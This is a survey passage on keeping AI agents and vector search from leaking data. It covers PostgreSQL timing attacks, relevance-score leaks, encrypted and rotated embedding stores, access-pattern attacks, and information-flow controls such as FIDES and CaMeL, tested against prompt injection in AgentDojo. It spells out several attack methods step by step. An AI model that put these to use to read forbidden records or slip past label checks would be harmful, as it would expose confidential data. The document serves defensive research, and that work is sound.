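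The experiments on VEDA used a million image descriptors with 82 roles, two million text vectors with 87 roles and 212,404 Amazon book reviews with 64 roles. The permissions came from a benchmark that gives each role access to the records of several departments. With 1.1 times the original storage, VEDA answered searches between 9 and 43 times as fast as HoneyBee, averaged over different queue lengths. HoneyBee did well in its developers' own test with 1.4 times the original storage, so the smaller budget here favours VEDA somewhat. A simpler variant, EffVEDA, answered searches nearly as fast as VEDA. On the image data, it planned the partitions in 2 to 4 seconds, while VEDA took between 77 seconds and 22 minutes.

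One of their experiments used queries that resembled records outside a role's permissions, which matters especially for agents because they often ask about things they are not cleared for. Both VEDA variants still had a recall of at least 99 percent, while HoneyBee and a single filtered index fell to between 90 and 93 percent. For users whose combined roles covered more than 80 percent of the data, however, Han and colleagues sent the search to a single filtered index because that took less computation.

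VEDA treats impurity as something that slows search, but impurity also matters for secrecy. It searches the pure indexes first and then briefly probes the impure ones. It continues in an impure index only if the distance from the query to the k-th nearest record found there, counting forbidden records, suggests that the index might improve the results. A forbidden record close to the query can therefore make the search longer.

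| Design | Vectors stored, relative to the data | What can depend on hidden records |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scan of a separate list of permitted records | 1 | Nothing in the search itself |
| Shared graph, following only permitted records | 1 | Which permitted records the search finds, and how long it takes |
| Shared graph with post-filtering | 1 | The same, and the number of results |
| One index per role | 5.3 to 15.1 for Han and colleagues | Nothing in the search itself |
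| Partly shared partitions | About 1.1 to 1.9 in the tests above | Time and results in partitions with hidden records |

Even with separate indexes, searches by other users can slow a shared machine.

### Missing checks and links between records

None of these designs helps if the software leaves out the permission check. *Securing the Agent* (2026), which describes a design for agents that query data stores shared by several customers, includes a test of retrieval that ranked records by relevance alone. As expected, this retrieval returned other customers' data in 98 to 100 percent of probes, because an embedding represents what a text is about and doesn't record who may read it.

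A check in the wrong place can also fail. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) simulated a common arrangement in which application code filters the results that a vector database returns. With typical programming errors in the filter, two of 1,000 queries (0.2 percent) leaked data. None leaked with PostgreSQL's row-level filtering. Those numbers are too small to establish a rate, because zero leaks in 1,000 queries is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3 percent. A better reason to put the check in the database is that one policy then covers every query, even when a programmer forgets about permissions. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of defences for retrieval systems, also concludes that late checks are far riskier than early ones.

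Some retrieval systems link related records, such as those that mention the same ship. A similarity search finds a few starting records, and the software then follows their links to collect more. In the naval store, the fuel order links to the frigate, and the frigate links to the sailing order. If the software checks permission only for the starting records, an agent that may read the fuel order but not the sailing order can receive both. According to *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, some recent attacks on such stores recover whole neighbourhoods of linked records that the attacker did not know about.

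Checking only the final list would hold back the sailing order but could still reveal its existence. Suppose the timetable and the leave list are connected only through the sailing order. If the software follows that path and then removes the sailing order, an agent that asks about the timetable gets the leave list and can infer that something hidden connects them. The software therefore has to check each record before following its links. The links need labels too. A link from the fuel order to the sailing order reveals that the sailing order exists, so the link's label has to dominate the labels of both records. If the store keeps a summary of everything known about the frigate, Denning's rule gives the summary the join of all its sources' labels, and an agent cleared to Restricted needs a different summary.

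Checking at each step depends on correct labels, and a longer walk is more likely to reach a mislabelled record. If 5 percent of Secret records are mislabelled Restricted, an agent whose search encounters one Secret record has a 5 percent chance of reading it, while an agent whose search encounters 20 has a 64 percent chance of reading at least one. *Protection Is Not One Event* reports that defences for systems combining similarity search with links remained vulnerable when 5 to 10 percent of the labels had random errors.

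### Response times in PostgreSQL

These tests count the forbidden records that reach the user. In the simulation of 1,000 queries, PostgreSQL's row-level security let none through. But in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, Espiritu and Cash (2026) reconstructed hidden rows of a PostgreSQL table with the same kind of protection, even though no query returned those rows.

The leak comes from an optimisation. By default, PostgreSQL applies the access policy before the user's own search conditions, because a condition might otherwise fail on a hidden row, for instance by dividing by zero, and the error message would reveal the row's contents. But applying the policy first often means reading the whole table. PostgreSQL therefore makes an exception for simple operators such as "equal to" and "less than", which produce no such visible effects. For these, it may use an index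 to find every matching row, hidden ones included, and apply the policy afterwards. The response time is then approximately

time to search the index + time to check the policy on each row that matched.

If a hidden row matches, PostgreSQL checks it and discards it, so the user gets an empty result slightly later than if no row in the table had matched.

Espiritu and Cash built a hospital database with a million patients and 10,000 doctors, each at a different clinic. The policy let doctors see only their own clinic's patients. The attacker had an ordinary doctor's account and timed responses over a network. On an idle server, a single test correctly showed whether a hidden row matched in practically every case. With the server's processors 95 percent busy, it was right 96 percent of the time, and taking the fastest of four measurements raised that to 99.9 percent. With 3,000 kilometres between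 attacker and database, accuracy on an idle server was still 99.8 percent.

The signal was strong because the policy had to look up each doctor's clinic in a second table. A policy that read the clinic from a user's session setting was faster to check, and with it a single measurement was 73 percent accurate on an idle server and close to chance on a busy one. Eight measurements on an idle server still gave 96 percent accuracy, so a faster policy reduces the leak but does not eliminate it.

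Dar, Hershcovitch and Morrison found this timing difference in 2023, but they used it only to test whether a particular value existed. Espiritu and Cash showed that it also works for queries about ranges and combinations of columns, and can therefore recover unknown values. They recovered 99.99 percent of the million social security numbers in two and a half hours. In a separate test, they started with the values in each column and tried to match them into 100,000 complete rows. When they began with the social security number, the most selective column, they recovered every row with no false ones in under two hours, using 14.3 million queries. Starting with the ZIP code and then the age took four and a half hours and found only 46 percent of the rows, because so many patients share those values that the timing became unreliable.

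Disk encryption made essentially no difference to the timings, because PostgreSQL has to decrypt the data into memory before it can search.

The test conditions favoured the attacker in some respects. The database was 185 megabytes and fitted in memory, so slow disks added no noise, and nothing limited the number of queries. A limit of ten queries a second would have stretched the row matching over more than two weeks, but it would protect an individual patient much less, since about thirty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one number from a billion. Espiritu and Cash assumed the kind of access that an agent has when it may write its own database queries. They leave open how much an agent limited to a few fixed search forms could recover.

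The attacker received only rows that the policy allowed, but the system still fails noninterference if response time counts as output, as it should for a user who can measure it.

### Relevance scores in text search

Search engines for text can leak through the answer itself. Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, two related and widely used products, rank documents with a formula that gives rare words more weight. If n of N documents contain a word, its weight is

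ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)).

The counts include documents that the user may not read. Suppose a store holds 1,000 records, and only one of the records that the agent can read contains the name "Bergen". If no hidden record contains the name, the name's weight is 6.50. If the hidden sailing order gives Bergen as the destination, n is 2 and the weight falls to 5.99. The permitted record's score drops by 8 percent because of a word in a record that the agent cannot open. The agent could not have deduced the destination from the fuel order, the leave list and the timetable.

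Büttcher and Clarke described this leak in 2005 in systems such as Apple's Spotlight. According to Espiritu and Cash, Wang and colleagues later demonstrated it in several cloud-hosted services, notably GitHub, whose search did not require a login. Espiritu and Cash know of no evidence that GitHub fixed the leak.

Those attacks could only test for words the attacker had already guessed. Espiritu and Cash found that autocomplete searches leak more, because their scores also depend on which hidden words begin with the letters typed. They tested this on up to 1,000 Enron emails in an index set up for autocomplete. In about six hours, they recovered every indexed word and every sequence of up to four words, without errors. From ten emails, they reassembled long, readable passages. They describe the result as a best case because their attacker could also add documents to the index and no one else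 changed it during the test. An agent that saves notes in the index it searches would also be able to add documents.

Embedding search doesn't have this weakness, because the cosine of the angle between a query and a record depends only on those two. The sailing order therefore cannot change the fuel order's score, but it can still change the number of results, their positions in the list and the time the search takes. If a service numbers its results before filtering, an agent that receives numbers 1, 4 and 5 can tell that two hidden records ranked second and third. Services that combine embedding and keyword search also still leak information through word counts.

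### Repairing the index and the policy

Each index on the hospital table was sorted by one column, such as the social security number, across all clinics. Espiritu and Cash replaced each one with an index sorted first by clinic and then by that column. A doctor's search then covers only the stretch of the index that holds the clinic's own patients, so PostgreSQL never has to check and discard hidden rows.

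They also had to rewrite the policy. The original looked up the doctor's clinic inside a function that PostgreSQL's query planner could not inspect. The new version puts the lookup directly in the policy, so the planner can find the clinic once and use it to choose the right part of the index. With both changes, the timing test was correct between 49 and 52.5 percent of the time, about as often as guessing would be. With either change alone, it was correct every time, because the planner either could not tell which clinic to look for or had only an index that mixed all the clinics.

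This repair suits policies that assign each row to one clinic, customer or department, but not policies that apply complicated logic to each row. It also becomes impractical for tables with many indexed columns, and it slows searches by administrators who are allowed to see everything, because matching values are no longer next to each other. An earlier repair by Dar and colleagues makes PostgreSQL check the policy against a dummy row when nothing matches, but it works only for columns without duplicate values.

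Security labels fall between the easy and the difficult cases. A rule that compares levels and categories row by row does not select one continuous stretch of an index. An administrator could instead give each label a code and sort the index by that code. The naval agent's clearance dominates eight labels, so its search would cover eight stretches and skip the four Secret ones. Espiritu and Cash tested only one clinic per doctor, so their results don't show whether PostgreSQL would use this index as intended or whether the timing difference would disappear.

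For text search, most earlier proposals calculate word weights only from documents the user may read, while Wang and colleagues suggested taking the weights from a public collection. Public weights alone would not fix autocomplete, because a hidden word would still add its weight to the score. Espiritu and Cash therefore propose that autocomplete use only words from documents the user may read.

Espiritu works for MongoDB, whose database competes with PostgreSQL, but the authors have published their scripts so that others can repeat the tests. They informed the developers of all three products in January 2026. All three acknowledged the report, and Elastic, which makes Elasticsearch, said it considered the problem low priority. Much of the repair is up to the people who design the tables and policies. These designers can also close the channel by keeping a physically separate index for each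 customer, but that brings back the overhead of running many indexes. A store with 21 labels in use would need only 21 indexes.

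## Experiments on encrypted and transformed vector stores

Attackers have reconstructed text from its embedding alone, so an operator who runs a search server with unencrypted embeddings can learn much of what the records contain, even if the records themselves are encrypted. Encrypting the embeddings with an ordinary cipher would hide them from the operator, but it would also break similarity search, because a good cipher turns similar inputs into unrelated outputs. For example, the embedding of the fuel order lies close to that of a question about refuelling, but the server can't tell this once both are encrypted.

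Researchers have tested four ways to search encrypted or transformed vector stores. *Homomorphic encryption* lets the server calculate with encrypted numbers and return encrypted scores. *Distance-comparison-preserving encryption* encrypts the embeddings but roughly keeps the order of the distances between them. *Secret geometric transformations* change the embeddings differently for each access policy, so that only a query transformed the same way lands near them. With *per-user key chains*, software decrypts the records a user may read and searches them unencrypted.

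### Calculating with encrypted embeddings

*PRAG* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a search system built on CKKS, a homomorphic cipher that allows addition and multiplication. A record's score is a sum of products, so the server can compute every score in encrypted form. But it can't directly compare the encrypted scores to find the highest, which a graph search requires at every step. PRAG therefore has two modes. In one, the server replaces each comparison with a polynomial that approximates it. In the other, the server sends the encrypted scores to the client, which decrypts them and replies with the next step to take.

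CKKS also adds a small error to each operation, so two records with nearly equal scores can swap places in the ranking. Li and colleagues choose the cipher's settings so that this should happen only when the difference between the scores is too small to matter.

The experiments tested both modes on 100,000 samples from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, using an eight-processor server and requesting ten results.

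| | Server approximates comparisons | Client makes comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Time per search | 1.29 seconds | 7.91 seconds |
| Data exchanged per search | 4.1 MB | 78.5 MB |
| Recall of the top ten | 72.45% | 74.45% |
| Time to build the index | 398 seconds | 289 seconds |

Four older encrypted schemes took between 166 and 4,107 seconds per search on the same task. PRAG is much faster, but an agent that runs 40 searches would still wait a total of 52 seconds in the faster mode and more than five minutes in the slower one.

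Letting the client make exact comparisons raised recall by only two points, so approximate comparison isn't the main reason that a quarter of the results are missing. The main reason may be the index. Li and colleagues keep its construction simple because building it takes millions of homomorphic operations, and each one adds error.

The server never sees an embedding, a question or a score, but it does see which clusters and graph points each search visits. In the interactive mode, the client's replies also reveal which candidates ranked highest at each step. PRAG currently assumes a single client key that decrypts everything in the store, so it protects the records from the storage company but doesn't separate a Restricted agent from a Secret one. An organisation could build a separate store for each label and derive the keys from a hierarchy like those described earlier, but the naval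 agent would then have to search up to eight stores.

### Decrypting before the search

Zhou, Feng and Yang (2025), in *Privacy-Aware RAG*, decrypt records before searching them. In their simpler design, each user has a key and a list of their rows. Software fetches and decrypts those rows, adds the public records and runs an ordinary search. In the other design, a user's records form a chain, and each record contains the key to the next one. As in the hashed chains described earlier, each key opens its own record and all later ones, but no earlier ones.

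Because the search runs on plain embeddings of permitted records, its results should be as good as those of an exact pre-filtered search. However, software has to decrypt a user's whole collection for each question or keep a decrypted copy in memory. A chain also has to be read in order, so if fetching one record takes a tenth of a millisecond, a chain of 100,000 takes ten seconds. Zhou and colleagues give security proofs but no measurements of speed or search quality, although they state that their encryption preserves the performance of the whole system.

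The storage server can observe which rows a user fetches. It may be able to observe more, because the paper's formulas are inconsistent about whether the address of the next record is encrypted. If it isn't, anyone with a copy of the disk can follow a user's chain of records and count them without a key. Each chain belongs to one user, so a record that five people are allowed to read has to be stored five times. One chain per security label would avoid the copies.

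*SAMEP* (Masoor, 2025) proposes a shared memory in which agents leave notes for one another. Each note can be open to everyone, only its owner, a group, a list of named agents or anyone who can decrypt it. The software encrypts the notes, but it searches by ordinary cosine comparison of embeddings, and Masoor describes no way to do this on encrypted embeddings. The operator of the index would therefore see the unencrypted embeddings.

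SAMEP's main performance figures, such as 43 milliseconds per query and a 73 percent cut in repeated work, are projections from published benchmarks of databases and caches, so they don't show how fast an encrypted store would be. Based on one of these benchmarks, Masoor puts ordinary vector databases at 50 to 100 milliseconds per query, which is 13 to 26 times as fast as PRAG's faster mode.

### Hiding embeddings by moving them

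Applying the same rotation to every embedding leaves the angles between them unchanged. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with the fuel order at (0.6, 0.8) and a question about fuel at (0.8, 0.6). Their cosine is 0.96. A quarter-turn takes them to (−0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), and the cosine is still 0.96. If the question gets a half-turn instead, to (−0.8, −0.6), its cosine with the rotated fuel order drops to 0.28. A server that stores only rotated embeddings can therefore rank them correctly if the question has the same secret rotation, but not otherwise.

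Trans-RAG, a system for sharing records between organisations, rotates embeddings using a different secret rotation for each access policy, and adds some noise and a slight distortion. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions. If two embeddings with d dimensions are given unrelated rotations, their cosine similarity is usually within about 1/√d of zero, which is 0.05 for d = 384.

Distance-comparison-preserving encryption multiplies each embedding by a secret factor and shifts it in a random direction. On the scale of the original embeddings, the shift is at most β/4, where the administrator chooses β, so the distance between two embeddings changes by at most β/2. If one record is closer to the question than another by more than β, it stays closer after encryption. A larger β hides more about the embeddings but makes search results less accurate.

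Another design appends extra numbers to each embedding, called an *anchor*, which are the same for every record under one policy. Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026), in *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, worked out how large the anchor has to be to keep policies apart. Let e be a record's embedding and q the question's, both of length 1. Each policy p has a rotation R_p and an anchor a_p of length 1, and the anchors of different policies are at right angles to each other. The software stores R_p e followed by M·a_p, and treats the question in the same way. The product of a question under policy p with a stored record is then

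- q·e + M², if the record is also under p, and
- R_p q · R_p′ e, if it is under another policy p′.

In the first line, the rotation leaves q·e unchanged and the anchors contribute M². In the second, the anchors contribute nothing because they are at right angles. Since q and e have length 1, the first product is at least M² − 1 and the second is at most 1. All the extended vectors have the same length, √(1 + M²), so converting the products to cosines doesn't change their order. Every record under the question's own policy therefore ranks above every other record if M² − 1 > 1, which means

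M² > 2.

The condition ranks records under the right policy first but doesn't exclude the others. If an agent asks for ten results under a policy that covers four records, the other six results will be forbidden records. A trusted program can remove them with a score cut-off. With M² = 3, for example, records under the right policy score between 0.5 and 1, and all others score at most 0.25.

A very large M causes a different problem in databases that rank by cosine. The published code for the anchor design uses 10⁹, which suits databases that rank by straight-line distance. When Nouyep and colleagues used that value with cosine ranking, the policies stayed separate but recall fell to 2 percent. A difference of 0.01 between two records shrinks to about 10⁻²⁰, which the computer rounds away, so the ranking within each policy was lost.

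### Separated but not confidential

Nouyep and colleagues ran the published code of Trans-RAG, the anchor design and distance-comparison-preserving encryption. They also combined Trans-RAG with the anchor design. They used three embedding models, which produce 384, 768 and 1,024 numbers per text. To test separation, they divided 3,600 medical documents equally among nine policies and asked 360 questions.

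Without access control, every question returned at least one forbidden document, and about 86 percent of all returned passages were forbidden, compared with 89 percent if documents were picked at random. With any of the transformations, no question returned a forbidden document in any of the three runs. Recall among permitted documents rose from 28 to 44 percent, the same as with pre-filtering. The transformations also largely preserved the ranking. The anchor design returned the same top ten results as an unprotected search, and the designs that add noise kept at least 91 percent of them.

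The researchers then tested whether the stored vectors kept the embeddings secret, whether users could forge a query for a policy they had no permission for, and whether the storage company could tell which records shared a policy. In the first two tests, the attacker had *matched pairs*, each an original embedding and its transformed version. The table shows how many pairs the attacker needed to reproduce 80 percent of the correct top ten results.

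| Mechanism | Pairs to recover embeddings | Pairs to forge questions (384 / 768 / 1,024 numbers) | Policy groups found, from 0 (chance) to 1 (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trans-RAG | 300–400 | 500 / 1,000 / 1,800 | 1.00 |
| Anchor design | 200–300 | 300 / 200 / 300 | 1.00 |
| Distance-comparison-preserving encryption | 300–400 | 500 / 1,000 / 1,200 | 0.97–1.00 |
| Trans-RAG with anchors | 200–400 | 500 / 1,000 / 1,800 | 1.00 |

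In the two-number example, one matched pair reveals the rotation. Longer embeddings need more pairs, but fewer than their length suggests, because most of their variation lies in a limited number of directions. For the model with 1,024 numbers, 291 directions account for 90 percent of the variation. Noise lowered the maximum accuracy of the recovered embeddings but hardly changed the number of pairs needed. Nouyep and colleagues measured in steps of 100 pairs or more on a single sample, so a difference between 200 and 300 pairs means little.

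Forging a question takes more pairs when each policy has its own secret rotation, because the attacker has to learn the whole rotation. The anchor design uses one rotation for all policies, so any user can learn it from records they are allowed to read, and then needs only one pair from the forbidden policy to find that policy's anchor. Forged questions returned between 84 and 100 percent of the results that a permitted user would have received. The attacker has to send these questions straight to the database, bypassing the trusted server that normally transforms them.

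The storage company could find the policy groups by clustering the stored vectors, without using any pairs. Embeddings of different texts share a common average direction, and each policy's rotation or anchor shifts that average differently, so the policies form separate clusters. Without the transformations, the grouping score was about 0.001, so the transformations cause this leak. The company doesn't learn what a policy is called, but in a larger naval store it could notice that one small group of records had doubled in size overnight.

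Recovery and forgery depend on a strong assumption about matched pairs. The embedding model is public, so anyone who has a document can compute its embedding, but the attacker also has to know which stored vector belongs to it. Nouyep and colleagues assume that a user gets several hundred such pairs for the forbidden policy by colluding with the storage company. They describe this as a test of what protection remains after pairs have leaked, not as a normal situation. A leak of 300 Secret documents is already a serious breach. The result matters most for later documents, because the same transformation protects them. For example, an officer who kept his old reports when he changed posts could work with someone at the storage company and use those reports to read embeddings of new ones.

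Nouyep and colleagues suggest changing the secret transformations regularly, to limit how many pairs exist for each, and having a trusted server authenticate every question, to keep out forged ones. They have not tested either measure, and neither would hide the policy groups.

### Records that come back together

Even if the server learns nothing from the embeddings, it may still see access patterns. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) showed in *More Than You Expect!* that these patterns alone can reveal what encrypted records are about. Their attack, SAGE, exploits the tendency of records on the same subject to appear in the same results.

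The paper illustrates the attack with seven encrypted medical records and five searches that return three records each. The server sees the sets {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4}, {2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7} and {4, 5, 6}. For every two records, the attacker divides the number of searches that returned both by the number that returned at least one. Records 1 and 2 came back together in two of the three searches that returned either one, which gives 2/3. Records 5 and 6 always came back together, which gives 1. Records 4 and 5 came back together in one of four, which gives 1/4. The attacker uses these ratios to split the store into {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6, 7}.

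The groups have no names yet, but an attacker who knows that record 2 is about cardiology and record 6 is about dermatology can label the rest. The attacker can also infer the subject of a search. The fifth search returned one cardiology record and two dermatology records, so it was probably about dermatology.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on four collections, with 2,000 searches that each returned 100 records. The attacker knew the categories of a random 1 percent of the records.

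| Collection | Categories | Always guessing the commonest | Copying the most closely linked known record | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news articles) | 4 | 45.1% | 79.8% | 84.3% |
| Yahoo Answers (questions from the public) | 10 | 31.8% | 57.1% | 64.9% |
| MedMCQA (medical exam questions) | 21 | 9.6% | 40.1% | 47.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 100 | 5.3% | 27.5% | 27.8% |

The 84.3 percent comes from the easiest case, with four broad categories. The simple rule in the fourth column does nearly as well as SAGE, so most of the information is in the access pattern and an attacker needs little skill to use it. With 1 percent of the photographs known, there were about 70 known records for 100 categories, so at least 30 categories had no example. With 5 percent known, accuracy on the photographs rose to 43 percent. On the news articles, 100 searches were enough for 80 percent accuracy.

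A second version of the attack uses no known records, only an estimate of how common each category is. It reached 66.9 percent on the news articles, with large differences between runs, but did worse on the medical questions and the photographs than always guessing the most common category. It found groups in both but often matched them to the wrong categories.

Encrypting the embeddings barely reduced the attack's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test in Quiver, an open-source database with distance-comparison-preserving encryption. At the strongest setting, searches found only 69 to 77 percent of the true nearest records, but the attack with known records lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on any collection. The encryption noise replaced some of the nearest records with others, usually on the same subject.

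The attack requires identifiers that stay the same between searches, a known list of categories, and either some labelled records or good estimates. A store of company documents may give an attacker fewer clues than a news archive. But a company that stores a navy's records could learn the subjects of a few when the navy publishes them, and use those to sort the rest.

### The price of hiding access

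Giving every record a new permanent name doesn't help, because searches still return the same records together. Zhang and colleagues simulated a store that changes all names after every 50 to 500 searches to stop the server from linking one period to the next. The attack's accuracy dropped substantially if the attacker could recognise the known records only in the first period, but much of it remained if the attacker could recognise them in every period. Methods such as oblivious RAM hide the accesses altogether, but Zhang and colleagues note that these methods require extra computing and communication.

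PRAG measures the overhead of a partial defence. The client mixes real searches with dummy ones that follow random paths through the index, and pads every search to the same length. The system can also re-encrypt the records and rebuild the index after a fixed number of searches, so that an attacker's earlier observations no longer apply. Li and colleagues simulated an attacker who watched 10,000 searches and tried to reconstruct the links in the index.

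| Dummy searches, as a share of real ones | Index rebuilt | Links recovered | Recall | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 34.7% | 72.45% | 1.00× |
| 30% | Never | 6.8% | 71.92% | 1.28× |
| None | Every 1,000 searches | 5.1% | 72.45% | 1.00× |
| 30% | Every 1,000 searches | 1.1% | 71.92% | 1.28× |

With both defences, 83.5 percent of the links the attacker inferred were false. The search times exclude rebuilding. If a rebuild takes as long as the original 398 seconds, it adds about 0.4 seconds to each of the 1,000 searches, and the two defences together make a search take about 60 percent longer.

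These figures concern links in the index, whereas SAGE infers subjects. Dummy searches would add false connections to the attacker's data, but SAGE worked well despite the errors that encryption introduced in Quiver. Only running SAGE against PRAG would show whether 30 percent dummies are enough.

### Values that the wrong reader cannot open

The defences so far mainly protect against the storage company. *AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) addresses agents that are allowed to query a database but mishandle what they fetch. In this system, every cell of the database has an access policy, and the tool that fetches a value encrypts it under that policy before the agent receives it. The system uses *identity-based encryption*, in which any string, such as the name of a policy, can serve as the public key.

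In their example, a personnel agent tells an assistant agent to send a manager, Alice, the salary of her employee Aron. The assistant confuses Aron with Aaron and fetches the wrong salary. The tool has already encrypted that salary for Aaron's manager, so Alice receives a value she can't read. She doesn't get Aron's salary either, because the design guarantees secrecy but relies on the agent for correctness.

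When an agent calculates something, it works on unencrypted values. Ordinary software around it, which the language model cannot influence, then encrypts the result so that only someone entitled to every input can decrypt it. This is the join rule, stated in terms of readers. It also covers implicit flows, as in the request "give Alice her own salary if Charlie earns more than 100,000, and otherwise Bob's". Alice is allowed to see her own salary and Bob's, but which one she receives would tell her whether Charlie earns more than 100,000, so decrypting the result also requires Charlie's key. Administrators can approve tools that release averages and similar statistics more widely, which is a form of declassification.

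Karthikeyan and colleagues report results for 914 test scenarios. This total counts 144 scenarios four times, once for each kind of accidental error, and includes 338 others, most of them attacks or harder tasks. No protected value reached an unauthorised reader in any of them. The agents completed about 84 percent of the scenarios correctly, with 94 to 99 percent correct on the accidental errors and an average of about 63 percent on the other 338. When data had to pass through a chain of four agents, the agents sent it to the right recipient 48 percent of the time. In twelve scenarios based on real data thefts, the agents never behaved correctly, but the encryption still kept the protected values from unauthorised readers.

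One agent had instructions to block questions that would identify the person with the highest or lowest value in a table, but it let them through. The encryption still protected the answers.

The perfect secrecy score is largely to be expected, since a reader without the right key can't decrypt a value however the agent behaves. It shows that the software followed its design in these tests. The design requires someone to attach the right policy to every cell beforehand, and the system stops with an error if a policy is missing. Row identifiers and column headings stay unencrypted so that the agent can find what it needs, and in the naval store they could reveal that a sailing order for the frigate exists. Readers can also draw further inferences from permitted results, and Karthikeyan and colleagues suggest adding differential privacy to address this.

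They also tested homomorphic encryption, which lets the agent calculate with data too sensitive for it to see. Sorting encrypted values requires comparisons, unlike adding them, and sorting 50 encrypted numbers took about 150 seconds on a machine with four processors.

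## Trials of agents under label-tracking controls

Label-tracking agents are meant to stop a misdirected value from leaving, whereas AgentCrypt lets it leave and relies on encryption to keep it unreadable. Software outside the language model keeps the agent's context label up to date and refuses any tool call that would send information to a destination whose label doesn't dominate that label. Researchers have built several such agents since 2025 and measured how many tasks they still complete. Most of the tests concern hostile instructions hidden in emails and web pages, so there is less evidence about secrecy than a reader might expect from the number of systems.

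### From a tool result to a permitted call

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe the loop for FIDES, an agent design from Microsoft.

1. A tool returns a result with a label. The label can cover the whole result or a single field, such as the body of an email but not its date.
2. The software raises the context label to the join of its old value and the new label.
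3. The model reads the result and proposes the next tool call, which takes the whole context label.
4. A policy check, written in ordinary code, compares the label of the data in the call with the label of the place it would go to.
5. If the check succeeds, the software runs the tool and labels the new result with the join of the labels of the call and of whatever the tool read. If the check fails, the software refuses the call and tells the model, which can try another way.

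The store still controls which records the agent may fetch, so *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends label tracking in addition to ordinary limits on an agent's permissions.

Suppose an officer cleared to Restricted with both categories gives the naval agent three tasks: copy the leave list into the duty officer's file, note the fuel deadline in the supply log, and post Friday's berth change on the port notice board. The agent reads the leave list and copies it into the file. Reading the fuel order then raises the agent's context label to Restricted with both categories, so the check blocks the note in the supply log. The check later blocks the notice too, although everything in the notice comes from the Public timetable.

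### Planning with sealed results

In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed the *Dual LLM pattern* as a way around this problem. One model plans and calls tools but never sees untrusted data, while a second, quarantined model reads the data but can't call tools. FIDES adapts the pattern to labels. If a result would raise the context label, the software stores it and shows the planning model only a name for it. The model can pass the name to another tool, and the software fills in the contents just before the call. The planning model sees all other results in full.

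When the planning model needs a fact from a stored text, it sends a question to the quarantined model. The software stores the answer as a new item and labels it with the join of the context's label and the source's label.

| Step | Context label if the model reads everything | Outcome | Context label if the software seals results | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the leave list | (Restricted, {Personnel}) | Read | (Public, ∅) | Sealed as item 1 |
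| Copy it to the duty officer's file | Unchanged | Allowed | Unchanged | Allowed |
| Fetch the fuel order | (Restricted, {Supply, Personnel}) | Read | (Public, ∅) | Sealed as item 2 |
| Note the deadline in the supply log | Unchanged | Refused | Unchanged | The quarantined model extracts the deadline as item 3, and the check allows it |
| Fetch the timetable | Unchanged | Read | (Public, ∅) | Read |
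| Post the berth change | Unchanged | Refused | Unchanged | Allowed |

Sealing limits label creep because the context label covers only what the planning model has read. Item 3 keeps the label of the fuel order, (Restricted, {Supply}), which the supply log's label dominates.

This works only if the plan doesn't depend on the sealed contents. If the officer says "book a tug if anyone has been recalled", the planning model needs the answer to that question. FIDES can limit the quarantined model to a fixed list of answers, such as yes or no, and reveal only the one it picks. The software records the answer's type next to its label, so a policy can be more lenient with a yes or no, which carries at most one bit, than with free text. In a store with security labels, that leniency is a declassification, which only someone with the authority to declassify can grant. Without that declassification,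 the context label rises to Restricted with Personnel and the check blocks the booking from going to an outside harbour office.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) relaxes the rule that the model reading the data can't use tools. Its planner can start a subagent that reads sensitive or untrusted data and calls tools, because the subagent has its own label and the software checks each tool call against that label.

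Costa and colleagues prove a weaker property than noninterference, called *explicit secrecy*. It covers data that a program copies or computes into a place observers can see, but not implicit flows, where the choice of action reveals information. An agent that has read the leave list could therefore signal a recall to an outsider by choosing to send a sealed copy of the Public timetable. They accept this gap because full noninterference would forbid nearly every action outsiders can see once the agent has read something secret.

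### FIDES and CaMeL

The usual test for these agents is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the chat service Slack. Costa and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o. Averaged over the four settings, a plain agent completed 84 percent of tasks without label checks and 42 percent with them. FIDES, with the same checks and sealed results, completed 50 percent. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the plain agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. No hostile instruction in the benchmark succeeded against any agent with checks.

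The losses depend on the kind of task. The plan must change with what the agent reads in only 5 percent of workspace tasks, but in 44 percent of banking tasks. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. The check blocks this because the file might come from an attacker, and Costa and colleagues count these failures as intended.

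These figures provide little information about secrecy labels. In the experiments, the software sealed results only when they were untrusted, never because they were confidential, so the trial didn't measure how well sealing limits the creep of secrecy labels. The software's confidentiality policies did check where data could go.

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL in the same year. As Girrens and Wang (2026) describe it in *SPA*, a privileged model turns the user's request into program code and a quarantined model interprets what the tools return. Each value carries a record of its sources and who may receive it, and every tool has a policy about those records. These policies can include rules that can't be enforced by comparing labels, but the guarantee then depends on each policy being written correctly. According to Kolluri and colleagues, a plan in CaMeL can't depend on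 what the tools return, whereas FIDES lets the agent open a sealed item and accept the higher label. They put the loss of completed tasks from such defences at up to 30 percent, slightly less than FIDES's results with GPT-4o imply.

### How many approvals the labels save

Kolluri and colleagues object to comparing a guarded agent that works alone with an unguarded one. Products such as GitHub Copilot ask a person before any action with consequences, so the useful comparison is how often each agent has to ask. Their agent, Prudentia, is built on FIDES. It has access to the labels and policies, and it must justify opening a sealed item before doing so. It can also ask a person to vouch for a document once, so an email that lists ten tasks needs one approval instead of ten.

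They counted the approvals needed in the AgentDojo tasks that each agent completed, and the share of all tasks completed without any approval.

| Agent | Approvals, o3-mini | Approvals, GPT-5 | Completed without approval, o3-mini | Completed without approval, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every action with consequences | 48.2 | 52.0 | 24.3% | 35.1% |
| Plain agent with label checks | 32.4 | 40.4 | 35.5% | 43.4% |
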